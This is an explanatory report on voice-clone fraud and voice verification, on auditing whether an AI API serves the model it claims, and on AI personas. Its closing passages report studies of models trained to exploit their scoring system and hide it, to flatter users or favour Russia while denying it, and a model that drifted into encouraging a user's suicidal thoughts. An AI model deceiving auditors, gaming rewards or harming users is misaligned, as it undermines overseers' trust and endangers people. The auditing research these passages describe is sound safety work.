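Training the checks together made the system better at rejecting fakes but nearly doubled its errors with ordinary strangers. At an equal error rate of 7.6 percent, the real speaker would be about 12 times as likely as a fake to produce a match, compared with 1.7 times in Hong and colleagues' figures for GPT-SoVITS. The two experiments used different fakes, so not all of the improvement comes from the added detector. A bank that wanted to let in only one stranger in 10,000 would have to set a much stricter threshold and reject many more than 8 percent of its customers.

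How the system combines the two scores also matters. Multiplying the two likelihood ratios can let strong evidence on one question offset weak evidence on the other. In a preliminary test by Kurnaz and colleagues, this method had an equal error rate of 26.8 percent against fakes. A formula that weighs strangers and fakes as separate possibilities reduced the rate to 17.8 percent.

The largest gain came from a better detector. With a basic detector, the system built by Kurnaz and colleagues had an equal error rate of 21.1 percent against fakes. Putting a model pre-trained on 436,000 hours of speech in front of the detector cut this to 7.6 percent. Hong and colleagues used the same kind of pre-trained model, but their detector still failed on unfamiliar programs. They had trained it on three programs and 30 speakers, while Kurnaz and colleagues had eight methods and 400 speakers. A wider range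 of examples probably helps a detector detect new fakes.

One competition entry did better than the best system by Kurnaz and colleagues. The organisers scored each combined system on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is as bad as ignoring the recordings, and they treated accepting a fake as 20 times as harmful as rejecting a real speaker. The Kurnaz system scored 0.196, while *USTC-KXDIGIT System Description for ASVspoof5 Challenge* (2024) reports 0.0756 for a system that could use outside data. If that system made all three kinds of mistake equally often, its error rate would be about 3 percent for each.

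Such averages are less reassuring when an impostor can choose which kind of fake to use. The USTC-KXDIGIT system scored below 0.09 against 15 of the 16 kinds, but 0.197 against the other.

The researchers also calculated these scores with the best possible threshold, which they picked after seeing the results. A bank has to pick its threshold in advance. When the organisers of ASVspoof 5 judged the leading fake-speech detectors by a threshold fixed beforehand, the detectors scored close to 1, which means their decisions were almost useless. This problem can be solved. The system by Kurnaz and colleagues scored 0.210 with a threshold chosen on other recordings, only slightly worse than its best possible score.

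But a threshold that works on one set of recordings may not work on the next. In *Joint Optimization of ASV and CM tasks*, Kurnaz, Mishra and colleagues (2026) describe their entry in a newer competition, WildSpoof. It scored 0.0515 on the set teams could use to check their progress and 0.2163 on the final set.

### What people can hear

Most people who answer a phone have no software to help them judge whether a voice is cloned. In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters in New Hampshire got a call in President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the state's primary. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, recount that a political consultant, Steven Kramer, was behind the calls and that a magician made the recording for $150 using ElevenLabs, a commercial service whose cheapest plan with cloning cost $5 a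 month. Regulators fined Kramer $6 million and the phone company that carried the calls $1 million.

Barrington and colleagues used the same service to clone the voices of 220 Americans. They played pairs of clips, usually a few seconds long, to 304 listeners and asked, without mentioning AI, whether the same person was speaking in both. When both clips were real and came from one person, the typical listener said "same" every time. When one clip was a clone, the typical listener still said "same" 83 percent of the time. When the clips came from two different people with similar voices, the figure was 11 percent.

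Tang and Groh (2026) ran a much larger study in *VIPBench*, with 1,290 listeners and 100 celebrities. They made the clones with a newer commercial program. When a pair had two different speakers, the speakers were always of the same gender and similar in age and background.

| Second recording | Share of answers that said "same speaker" |
|---|---|
| Another part of the same recording | 91% |
| Same person, another recording | 69% |
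| Clone of the same person | 59% |
| Different person | 26% |

Listeners accepted clones less often than in the earlier study, but they also accepted fewer real recordings. Differences between recording sessions may explain this. In the first two rows, people were good at matching two parts of one interview but much worse at matching two interviews, where the microphone, room and speaker's mood may have changed. Barrington and colleagues' speakers had recorded themselves answering a series of prompts, probably in one sitting, which would have made matching easier.

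When listeners like these think two voices belong to the same person, that is weak evidence of identity. They are only about 2.7 times as likely to think so when the second voice is the real speaker as when it is a different person of similar age and background, and 1.2 times as likely as when it is a clone.

People and software also disagree about clones. At the same high similarity score, Tang and Groh's listeners were less likely to say "same" for a clone than for a real recording, so some clones that pass a software check sound like someone else to people. Tang and Groh suggest training software on listeners' judgments as an extra defence. This might catch some clones, but these listeners also rejected 31 percent of genuine pairs from different recordings, so a bank that copied their judgments too closely would reject many real customers.

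### Whether it helps to know the speaker

The clerk might object that she knows her director's voice, because they talk every week. Most of the listeners in these studies did not know the voices they heard. Tang and Groh's speakers were famous, but in 78 percent of trials the listener did not pick the right name.

There is less evidence about familiar voices. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, 47 people rated real and cloned recordings of themselves and of a friend. They found the clones less trustworthy and competent than the recordings, or about equally so. Another 47 people, who knew none of the speakers, tended to rate the clones higher than the recordings. So people who know a voice seem to notice something missing from a clone. But rating a voice as less trustworthy is different from judging that it isn't the speaker's, and a clerk who hears a clone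 of her director may just think the director sounds a bit flat that day.

Familiarity can also help an impostor, because a fraudster needs the clerk to connect the cloned voice with the person it copies. Participants in *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026) often recognised whose voice had been cloned, even though the clone did not bring back their whole impression of the person.

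Kato describes an experiment by Hayashi and colleagues with 798 regular viewers of a VTuber, an online entertainer who appears as an animated character. When the viewers heard the entertainer's voice paired with someone else's, 56 percent said both were the same person, although software could easily tell them apart. The viewers did even worse with unfamiliar voices. The experiment used only one entertainer and one question of each kind, and acting changes a voice, so the clerk would probably do better with her director. But knowing a voice seems to make people more willing to say they hear it.

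### Whether people can spot a synthetic voice

A listener who can't tell whose voice it is might still notice that it is artificial. Barrington and colleagues asked a separate group of 300 people whether single clips were real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67 percent of the real voices and 61 percent of the clones, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

Lavan and colleagues found that listeners were even worse at telling real voices from clones. In one experiment, 50 British listeners heard 40 real voices and 40 ElevenLabs clones, and called 62 percent of the real voices and 58 percent of the clones human. In another, 50 new listeners called 72 percent of the real voices and 70 percent of the clones human. The researchers had removed breaths, clicks and hesitations from all the recordings, and every speaker read a prepared sentence, so listeners had fewer cues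 than they would in a conversation.

Lavan and colleagues mixed the same 40 real recordings with two kinds of AI voice. Listeners called 81 percent of the real recordings human when the AI voices weren't modelled on anybody and sounded less natural, but 62 percent when the AI voices were good clones. This is a small-scale example of Rini's worry that good fakes will make people doubt genuine recordings.

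Later research has not found an easy remedy. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) again found that people do better than chance at telling AI voices from real ones, in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI speech but did not improve their answers.

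Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking and asking open-ended questions, because listeners in their research did better with longer clips and with unrehearsed speech. In a follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 57 percent for scripted clips, 77 percent for unscripted ones and 83 percent for clips that contained both. Background noise was one of the clues that listeners mentioned most often, but it did not help them.

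That is sensible, but the listeners only heard recordings, and the clones in the unscripted clips repeated what a real person had said, so nobody tested a live conversation. The longer clips were also often the unscripted ones, so it is hard to know whether the length or the lack of a script helped. And these listeners knew that their task was to spot fakes, whereas a clerk with an urgent payment to make is listening to what the director wants.

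### Whether banks should still check voices

NIST banned voice comparison in July 2025: "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used." Voice is not acceptable even as one check among several, whereas faces and fingerprints are still allowed if they are used together with a physical device such as a phone or a security key. Agencies may still send login codes by phone call or text message, with extra precautions. The rule is for federal agencies, and private banks do not have to follow it.

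Amazon is also ending its voice-checking service for call centres, Amazon Connect Voice ID. The service launched in 2021, and support ends on 20 May 2026. In Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop*, the fraud consultant Simon Marchand says Amazon lacked the expertise and had invested too little. Amazon sent its customers to Pindrop, which sells voice checks along with detection of fake speech, so the closure is not necessarily a judgement against voice checks.

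Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve conference in 2025 that AI had "fully defeated" voiceprint checks. American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* reports his remark and the industry's reply, and nobody in the article claims that voice checks are safe by themselves. Jim Mortensen, an adviser on bank fraud, said the industry had long known that impostors could fool them. In 2023, journalists got past banks' voice checks with clones of their own voices.

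Mortensen argues that banks should keep voice checks because each added check makes fraud harder. A bank can also ask for a PIN, run a fake-speech detector, and monitor how a customer types or swipes. Adam Gill of Stearns Bank also wants to add checks rather than abandon biometrics. In American Banker's survey of 125 executives at banks, credit unions and payment companies, a third said they had encountered deepfake attacks and changed their procedures, 47 percent were preparing for them, and 20 percent had no formal plan.

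Adding a voice check to a phone and PIN gives some extra protection. A thief who has stolen both still needs a recording of the customer to clone their voice. Finding one takes extra work for a gang that has bought 10,000 stolen PINs and knows nothing about their owners.

Some companies sell voice as a replacement for other checks. Biometric Update reports that Metro Credit Union in Massachusetts planned to let its nearly 200,000 members get into their accounts with just their voice, according to the vendor, Illuma. Another vendor, Veridas, can point to a laboratory test in which its software had to block every fake. But that was a level 1 test, which covers only the simplest attacks, so it doesn't show how well the software would block a good clone.

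AIB falls somewhere in between. Its phrase replaces security questions, although the bank says it may still ask some while it introduces the system. If a voice match lets a caller skip the questions, a thief with a cloned voice no longer needs to know the answers, so the account may be less safe than before. A bank could instead ask everyone the same questions and use the voice check only to find calls that need more attention. If the software wrongly rejected 5 percent of genuine callers, they would have to answer a few extra questions, and a thief with a perfect clone would still need to know as much as before.

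## How to check which AI model produced an output

A company that builds on an AI model often rents it through an API, which lets its software send questions and get text back. The provider labels the text with the name of the model the company paid for, but the company can't see what produced it. In model substitution, the provider uses a different model, or an altered version of the right one, under that name.

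In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied 17 unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. Researchers had used these resellers in 187 academic papers. The team tested 24 connections, each sold as a particular model, from three of the resellers. Eleven failed a check that compared their answers with the real model's, and another three gave answers unusually far from the real model's. Such a check can support a suspicion that a reseller has substituted another model, but can't prove it.

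### What counts as the same model

In the strictest sense, two systems are the same model if they have the same weights, the numbers that determine a model's output. A provider can compress the weights by storing each number less precisely, which saves memory and slightly changes the output. It can also fine-tune the weights, or keep them and rewrite the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. It can also replace both the model and the system prompt while keeping the product name.

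An overseer cares about changes to a model that could invalidate earlier checks. Compression can be one, though it is sometimes harmless. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that a large Llama model from Meta scored 78.2 percent on a broad multiple-choice exam at full precision and 77.8 percent after compression, but a small Llama model fell from 20.4 to 15.2 percent on a set of mathematics problems.

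A different model can change the results much more. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84 percent of questions on a medical test correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37 percent through each of the three resellers that Zhang and colleagues tested. In their safety tests, some resellers' answers were nearly twice as harmful as the official model's, while others were less harmful. An evaluator who tested Gemini through a reseller could therefore report a danger the official model doesn't pose, or miss one it does.

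Fine-tuning or a new system prompt can change how a model behaves without changing its exam scores. If a bank's assistant has had extra training on sales conversations, its overseer needs to examine it again, even if it still knows as much about mortgages. A provider may have an innocent reason for a change. Cai and colleagues mention sending requests to a less busy version of a model when the usual one is overloaded. The overseer still needs to know about the change, because the earlier examination covered a different version.

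### How recognisable a model's style is

AI models have writing habits, and software can recognise them more reliably than it can recognise most people's. For *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues collected 11,000 answers from each of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek). They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each and tested it on the rest. It identified the right chatbot 97.1 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The researchers themselves were right only 60 to 70 percent of the time when choosing between two models, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU study shows large language models have distinctive styles*.

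Many of the habits are word choices. ChatGPT favoured "certainly" and "such as", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". The classifier was still right 88.9 percent of the time when the researchers trained and tested it on answers with the words in random order. Scientific American reports that medical vocabulary also differs, with ChatGPT writing "glucose" more than twice as often as "sugar" and Gemini doing the reverse.

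Models also have habits when they make arbitrary choices. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) asked four models 20 times each to choose an African animal from a list of six. GPT-5.6 Luna always chose the giraffe and Kimi K2.6 always chose the lion, while Claude Sonnet 5 chose the elephant 18 times. When asked which animal best symbolises Africa, all four chose the lion every time, so the useful questions are those with no obvious best answer. With ten well-chosen questions, the method picked the correct model from 25 candidates 99 percent of the time.

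Rewriting removes less of a model's style than one might expect. Sun and colleagues had another model rewrite the chatbots' answers, then trained and tested new classifiers on the rewritten text. The classifiers' accuracy was about 91 percent after paraphrasing, 92 percent after translation into Chinese and 58 percent after summarising. These figures measure how much information about the source survives rewriting, and a classifier trained only on the original answers might do worse on rewritten ones.

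Closely related models are harder to tell apart. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) used a simpler classifier than Sun's and identified the right model among eight from different families 81 percent of the time. With pairs of Llama models, the same method was right only 61 to 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. If it was equally accurate on both models in a pair, a verdict for one over the other would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6 to 2.6. A provider that wants to save money is quite likely to substitute a smaller or older relative of the model it advertises, and style is least useful for detecting that kind of substitution.

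A classifier can also only attribute answers to models it was trained to recognize. Sun and colleagues trained one without Grok's answers, then had it label them, and it attributed 82.8 percent to ChatGPT. If it labelled about 97 percent of ChatGPT's own answers correctly, the label "ChatGPT" was only about 1.2 times as likely for an answer from ChatGPT as for one from Grok. For the original classifier, that ratio was about 130 if its mistakes were spread evenly over the other models. An overseer who doesn't know which models a provider might substitute can't rely on the higher figure.

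### How one model acquires another's style

Developers often train models on text written by other models, and the style can come along with the content. Sun and colleagues measured this with two models, one from Meta and one from Google, that had not yet been trained to hold conversations. They trained both on the same ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier had identified the right model 96.3 percent of the time among four chat models, including the two developers' own chat versions, but it could tell the newly trained pair apart only 59.8 percent of the time, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. In a second experiment, they trained one copy of Alibaba's Qwen model on answers by Llama and an identical copy on answers by Google's Gemma. A classifier could then tell the two copies apart 98.9 percent of the time.

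A text in ChatGPT's style may come from ChatGPT or from a model that learned from it. Style can therefore be evidence of which model another model learned from. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried to identify a "student" model's "teacher" from the student's output. They found that students copied their teachers' patterns of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, but that shared word sequences alone did not reliably identify the teacher.

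*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) tries to identify the teacher, the model whose output was used to train a student model. It compares the student with an earlier version of itself to see which candidate teacher's text has become relatively more probable. The method identified the right teacher in several known cases, including models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. It is unclear which model the method would identify if one had written the training text and another had paraphrased it.

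A student model doesn't inherit all of its teacher's style, however. Modarres and colleagues compared three student models with the larger models they had learned from. Their classifier could tell teacher from student about 75 percent of the time for a Llama pair, 78 percent for a Gemma pair and 99.6 percent for a Mistral pair. An overseer with samples from both models may therefore be able to tell them apart, but one with only the teacher's samples may mistake the student for the teacher.

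Prompts can change a model's style too. Sun and colleagues told four models to answer in one short paragraph, or without any formatting, and classifiers still identified them 93 and 91 percent of the time, respectively. But those prompts didn't ask a model to write like a different one. A prompted model can sometimes pass for a human reviewer, so it might also pass for another chatbot. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) showed in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* that a provider can also adapt a weaker model itself to pass style-based identity checks as a stronger one.

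### Asking a model what it is

Asking a model for its name is an unreliable check, even when nobody is trying to deceive. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. One likely reason is that their training data contained text by OpenAI's models, including statements that OpenAI was the developer.

Four models that reason before answering did better in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025). They gave the right family, such as Claude or Gemini, in 314 of 320 trials, but none gave its exact model name. In tests by Cai and colleagues, models likewise gave only their family and developer, and they answered direct questions about their size or compression correctly less than 5 percent of the time. Knowing the family doesn't help an overseer who suspects that a provider has replaced a large Claude model with a small one.

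A dishonest provider can also control how a model answers when asked what it is. Cai and colleagues told Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models in a system prompt that they were Llama, made by Meta, and the models then identified themselves much less accurately. A few still named their real developer. A provider could prevent even this by detecting questions about identity and sending them to the genuine model, while a cheaper model handled everything else. The answer "I am Claude" would then be about as likely from a dishonest service as from an honest one, so its likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

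### Asking a model whether it wrote a text

Asking a model whether it wrote a text is also unreliable. In an early test, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, 2024) showed GPT-4 pairs of news summaries, each with one summary it had written. It picked its own 73.5 percent of the time. When shown one summary at a time, it did much worse and rarely said that a summary was its own, even when it was.

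Later models have not clearly solved the problem. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave ten models a list of all ten names and asked which one had written each text. The models were right 10 to 11 percent of the time, while random guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. With texts of about 500 words, 97.7 percent of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, though those models had written only 40 percent of the texts. In their written reasoning, the models often associated good writing with those two families.

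*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) reports that much of the disagreement between studies comes from how the question is asked. The study tested 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and computer code. When shown a pair of texts, the best models picked their own about 80 percent of the time or more. When shown a single text, most models were right close to 50 percent of the time, about what guessing would give. An overseer with a disputed output usually has only a single text, so for most models, a "yes" would be very weak evidence that the model wrote it.

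Even models' success at picking their own text from a pair is partly misleading, because they tended to pick the text they judged to be better. They did well against text by weaker models and worse than chance against text by stronger ones. This preference doesn't fully explain the results, since most models still did somewhat better than chance against models of similar ability. But a model that picks the better of two texts will fail to identify its own whenever the other is better.

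Training can also teach a model to give the wrong answer about which model wrote a text. St. Amand and colleagues used a few hundred examples to train an OpenAI model to identify a Qwen model's text as its own. When the trained model then judged writing, it ranked the Qwen model's answers more than one place higher on average than it had before. An overseer who asks a model to identify its own outputs would need to know that nobody had trained it this way.

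### How a statistical audit works

A statistical audit looks for differences across many answers. The auditor sends the service a batch of prompts and works out what replies to expect from the claimed model, usually by running a trusted copy. The auditor then calculates a score for how far the service's replies differ from the expected ones. Some difference is due to chance, so the auditor also runs the test on services known to be honest and sets a threshold that few of them exceed.

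Two rates describe how good an audit is. The false-alarm rate is the share of audits of honest services that raise an alarm. The power is the share of audits of dishonest services that raise one. An audit that raised an alarm at random 5 percent of the time would have a false-alarm rate and a power of 5 percent, so it would be useless.

One such audit is model equality testing, which Cai and colleagues tried out on compressed models. It measures the similarity of two replies by counting the positions at which both have the same token. The auditor then calculates

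difference = average similarity within the service's replies + average similarity within the trusted copy's replies − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

If one model wrote both sets, replies from different sets are about as similar as replies from the same set, so the difference between the two similarities is close to zero. To find out how large this difference can get by chance, the auditor mixes the two sets, divides them at random and recalculates it, and repeats this 1,000 times. If fewer than 5 percent of the random divisions give a difference at least as large as the real one, the auditor raises an alarm.

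For smaller models, the power of this test was always below 20 percent and usually close to 5 percent, even when every reply came from the compressed version. The test worked better on larger models, but its power dropped when Cai and colleagues mixed genuine and compressed replies. When only 20 percent of the replies came from the compressed version, the power was about 5 percent, no better than raising alarms at random.

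Other tests also had trouble with compression. Classifiers like Sun's were right about 50 percent of the time at telling a model from its compressed version. Exam scores were often too close to separate the two, and a provider could send exam questions it recognized to the genuine model. Requiring replies to match word for word would lead an auditor to accuse honest providers along with dishonest ones. Cai and colleagues turned off random word choice and sent 100 prompts to several providers, but the replies never exactly matched those from their own copy of the model.

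The strongest software test compared the probabilities the model gave to each word. But many providers don't release enough of these probabilities, and small differences in hardware and software can change them.

### An audit that allows for honest differences

Honest providers run the same model in different ways. One may use a higher temperature, which makes the model choose less probable words more often, and another may discourage repetition. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents an audit designed to ignore these differences and catch a provider who substitutes another model for only some requests.

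The auditor first runs a trusted copy of the claimed model over each reply and checks how improbable it would have found each word. The score for a reply is

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

Less probable words have higher surprise, and the expected surprise is the average surprise if the claimed model had generated the words. A score near zero is ordinary, while a score above 3 means the reply contains many words the claimed model would rarely generate in that context.

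The auditor then adjusts for the provider's settings. A high temperature makes all the replies somewhat more surprising, so the auditor finds the temperature at which the scores for the whole batch add up to about zero and uses the scores at that temperature. Replies from a substitute model often remain unusual after this adjustment, because no single temperature makes another model's word choices look typical.

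Finally, the auditor counts the replies that score above 3. To set the threshold for this count, Mei and colleagues ran the claimed model with 16 to 19 different combinations of ordinary settings and simulated 2,000 honest audits of each. For each combination, they found the count that only 5 percent of audits exceeded, and they used the highest one. The thresholds were between 5 and 8 such replies in a batch of 200.

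They tested the audit on 143,955 real responses. Across 26 honest endpoints, meaning separate services that offered one of two open models, the false-alarm rate was never above 6.9 percent. To simulate cheating, they mixed in replies from other models. When a substitute wrote 10 percent of the replies, an audit of 200 requests had a power of at least 69 percent in 13 of 16 settings. These are some of the results for Qwen3.8-27B as the claimed model:

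| Substitute | Length of replies | Power at 5% substitution | Power at 10% | Power at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Short | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Smaller Qwen model | Short | 29% | 83% | 100% |
| Previous Qwen release, outside provider | Short | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Previous Qwen release, outside provider | Long | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Previous Qwen release, developer's platform | Long | 0% | 0% | 7% |

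All three settings below 69 percent involved the previous release of the claimed model. The table leaves out the third, which was the developer's version with short replies, at 42 percent. Doubling the batch to 400 requests raised the 33 percent figure to 62 percent but didn't raise the figure for the developer's version with long replies. A passed audit therefore gives little assurance that a provider isn't quietly keeping an old release in service.

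Auditing 200 requests costs less than 16 cents in API charges and takes a few minutes of computing. But the audit requires the claimed model's weights, so an outside overseer can't use it on a closed model such as Claude or Gemini without the developer's help.

### What an alarm is worth

In the 13 better settings, an alarm was at least ten times as likely when the service substituted 10 percent of replies as when it was honest (0.69 / 0.069). A pass was at least three times as likely when the service was honest (0.931 / 0.31). If one in 20 services cheats in this way, an alarm that is ten times as likely from a cheating service raises the chance that this one is cheating from 5 percent to about 34 percent, which justifies investigating further but not accusing it.

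The honest services behind these figures all used fairly ordinary settings. Mei and colleagues also tested a service that openly added its own system prompt, and the audit raised an alarm 79 percent of the time for short replies and 99 percent for long ones. The service may well have been running the right weights under different instructions. Repeating the audit wouldn't rule this out, because the same prompt would probably cause the same alarm. The overseer would do better to ask the provider about its settings and repeat the calibration with them.

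Passing a check is also limited evidence that a service always uses the model it claims. Mei and colleagues assumed that a dishonest service chooses at random which requests to send to the substitute. A real provider might use the substitute only at busy times, and an audit at a quiet time would then miss it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues similarly note that when one of the resellers passes a check during one period, that doesn't show it will keep using the same model.

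### Why one answer can't reveal partial substitution

Suppose a service sends a random 10 percent of its requests to a cheaper model. Even a perfect test of one reply would miss the substitution 90 percent of the time, because that reply would come from the model the service claims to use. But a patient who asks the service 20 medical questions has an 88 percent chance of getting at least one answer from the cheaper model.

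Real tests are imperfect, and a substitute's reply may look ordinary. Suppose 1 percent of the genuine model's replies score above 3, compared with 40 percent of the substitute's. These rates are assumptions, but they give results within the range that Mei and colleagues found. At these rates, the substitute is 40 times as likely as the genuine model to produce a reply this odd. Suppose also that only one in 20 services substitutes, and only for 10 percent of requests. Then one reply in 200 comes from a substitute, and the chance that a substitute wrote any given odd reply is only about 17 percent. The auditor also has no good way to adjust for the service's temperature from a single reply.

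The pattern is visible in a batch of 200 replies. An honest service would produce about 2 odd replies. The dishonest one would produce about 10, with 8 from the substitute's 20 replies and 2 from the genuine model's 180. With a threshold of 7, the audit would catch the dishonest service about three times in four and would almost never flag an honest one.

Now suppose the overseer has confirmed that the service uses a substitute model for 10 percent of its replies, and wants to know whether the substitute wrote one particular answer, such as advice a customer received about a loan. If the answer is odd, the chance that the substitute wrote it is about 82 percent. If it looks ordinary, the chance is about 6 percent. Of the substitute's 20 replies, 12 look ordinary, and the overseer can't tell from the scores which ones they are.

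Even with a batch of 20,000 requests, which would give the overseer a very precise estimate of the share of substituted replies, an ordinary-looking answer would still have about a 6 percent chance of being the substitute's. The customer's answer probably wasn't in the audit batch, so the overseer also has to assume the service treated the customer's request like the auditor's. To find out which model wrote that one answer, the overseer would need a trustworthy record made when the answer was generated, such as one signed by the hardware that ran the model.

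## What a steady AI persona shows about the model behind it

Most people who use an AI system have only its persona to judge it by, because they have no signed record of which model answered them and don't run statistical audits. The bank could switch the model behind its assistant, or train the old one to sell more loans, and keep the persona either way. A customer who notices the same name and the same dry, patient manner as last year might then wrongly conclude that it is the same system and will treat customers as it did before.

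Some definitions seem to rule out a persona that stays the same while its conduct changes. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across everything one speaker writes. Behaviour may vary (someone might write formally at work and casually to friends), but the values must stay consistent. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper, describes personas as stable profiles of dispositions that an observer can recognise again. If the assistant has kept its persona in this sense, by definition it has kept its dispositions. But customers see only its tone, manner and some stated values, and have to guess its dispositions from those.

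### How developers make a persona

A language model first learns to predict text by people and characters of every kind, so it can continue a conversation in many voices. In later training, the developer teaches it to answer in one voice, usually that of a helpful assistant. A company that pays to use the model can then adjust the character with a system prompt.

A prompt strongly affects the persona, whichever model receives it. *Stable Personas* (2026) instructed several companies' models to express a persona at low, moderate or high intensity, then scored the results. The instructions accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in scores. The choice of model accounted for 0.3 percent in the models' self-ratings and 2.6 percent in observers' ratings. The 90 percent partly reflects the design, since the three intensities were meant to produce very different scores. Even so, an observer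 could have learned almost nothing from these scores about which model was expressing the persona.

Developers can also train a persona into a model's weights, a process called character training. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI do this but don't publish the full details. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released a complete method with code in *Open Character Training*, and used it to train 11 personas into each of three small models from Meta, Alibaba and Google.

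Maiya and colleagues first wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each persona. Those for the humorous persona included "I am comfortable acknowledging my own imperfections humorously". A larger model then answered a set of prompts while following the statements, and a smaller model answered the same prompts without them. Training pushed the smaller model towards the larger model's answers and away from its own. Finally, the smaller model wrote 10,000 reflections on its new character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and they trained it on those too.

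To measure the result, they offered each model two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without saying which it had chosen. Another model read the answer and judged which trait it showed. From 25,000 such choices, they ranked about 150 traits by how strongly the model preferred them. The three models came from different companies and started with noticeably different characters. Before training, their rankings had an average correlation of 0.44, where 1 would mean identical rankings. After all three had learned the same "loving" persona, the correlation was 0.87, so their characters were nearly the same. The judge had also supplied the example answers, which may have inflated the agreement.

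Personas trained this way are also hard to remove. Maiya and colleagues told the models to ignore any role-play and answer in a way that felt true to their real identity. Models given a persona only through a system prompt often went back to answering like a generic assistant, while the trained models mostly stayed in character. An overseer can sometimes expose a prompted persona by asking the model to drop it. If the persona remains, it is probably in the weights, but the overseer still doesn't know whose weights they are.

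Software may still be able to distinguish two models that use the same persona, as the tests in the previous section did with chatbots' ordinary answers, but the bank's customers can judge only by what they hear and remember.

### One model with many personas

A change of persona can also leave most of a model's behavior unchanged. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (Brennan and Cheong, 2026) describes 17 characters built on a single model. The characters had the same tools and memory settings and differed only in a written description of who they were.

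All 17 answered factual questions correctly, in very different voices. Brennan and Cheong then compared the advice of a sceptical character and an earnest one. Asked about a colleague who kept taking credit for the user's work, both recommended a calm, direct conversation and suggested almost the same words for it. Only the sceptic distinguished a careless colleague from a malicious one or advised collecting evidence and taking it to a manager if necessary. The two characters shared 8 of 14 pieces of advice across this question and one about a friend's weak novel.

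These are case studies with two questions, so the 8 in 14 is only a rough indication, but it suggests that a persona affects more than tone. Someone with a malicious colleague would be better off with the sceptic. But a customer who met the earnest character on Monday and the sceptic on Tuesday would probably conclude, wrongly, that the company had replaced the model.

A model can also leave its usual persona during a conversation, even if nobody changes its weights or prompt. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) shows how to measure this from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing each word. The method builds on persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in the activations that corresponds to one trait, such as flattery, and researchers can use it to monitor, strengthen or weaken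 that trait.

Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 roles, including an editor, a jester and a ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each. They averaged the activations for every role, did the same for the model's normal answers, and calculated

Assistant Axis = average for normal answers − average over all the roles

A model's position along this axis shows how close it is to its default character. Personas such as consultant and reviewer were near the Assistant end, and bard and ghost were at the other. When Lu and colleagues pushed the activations away from the Assistant end, the models became more likely to claim other identities, and pushing harder often produced a mystical, theatrical style.

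Coding and practical questions kept the models near the Assistant end of the axis, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature moved them away from it. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted steadily away from the Assistant end and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. Keeping its activations within a normal range reduced such responses without making the model less capable.

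An overseer who tests an assistant only on routine requests may therefore see a steady persona that would not last through a harder conversation. Monitoring the axis would help, but a normal reading doesn't show that everything else is normal. In ordinary chats, the main directions that separated one persona from another explained only 19 to 34 percent of the variation in the models' activations, so a slight preference for one lender's loans could easily be in the rest.

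### Changes that ordinary conversation can miss

Researchers have tested how well auditors can find a change they know somebody has made. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the system that scored its answers and not to reveal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the aim, and three found it.

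In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, all presented as PRISM-4, an assistant from a fictitious company. Each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. For half of the models, the training data included 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones, so that the model would behave normally most of the time. They also trained all 56 models not to admit to the behaviour.

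An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. When the agent could only chat with the model and set its system prompt, one of the guesses was right in 35.5 percent of runs. The best extra tool, which had the model continue plain text outside the usual format of a chat with an assistant, raised that to 58 percent.

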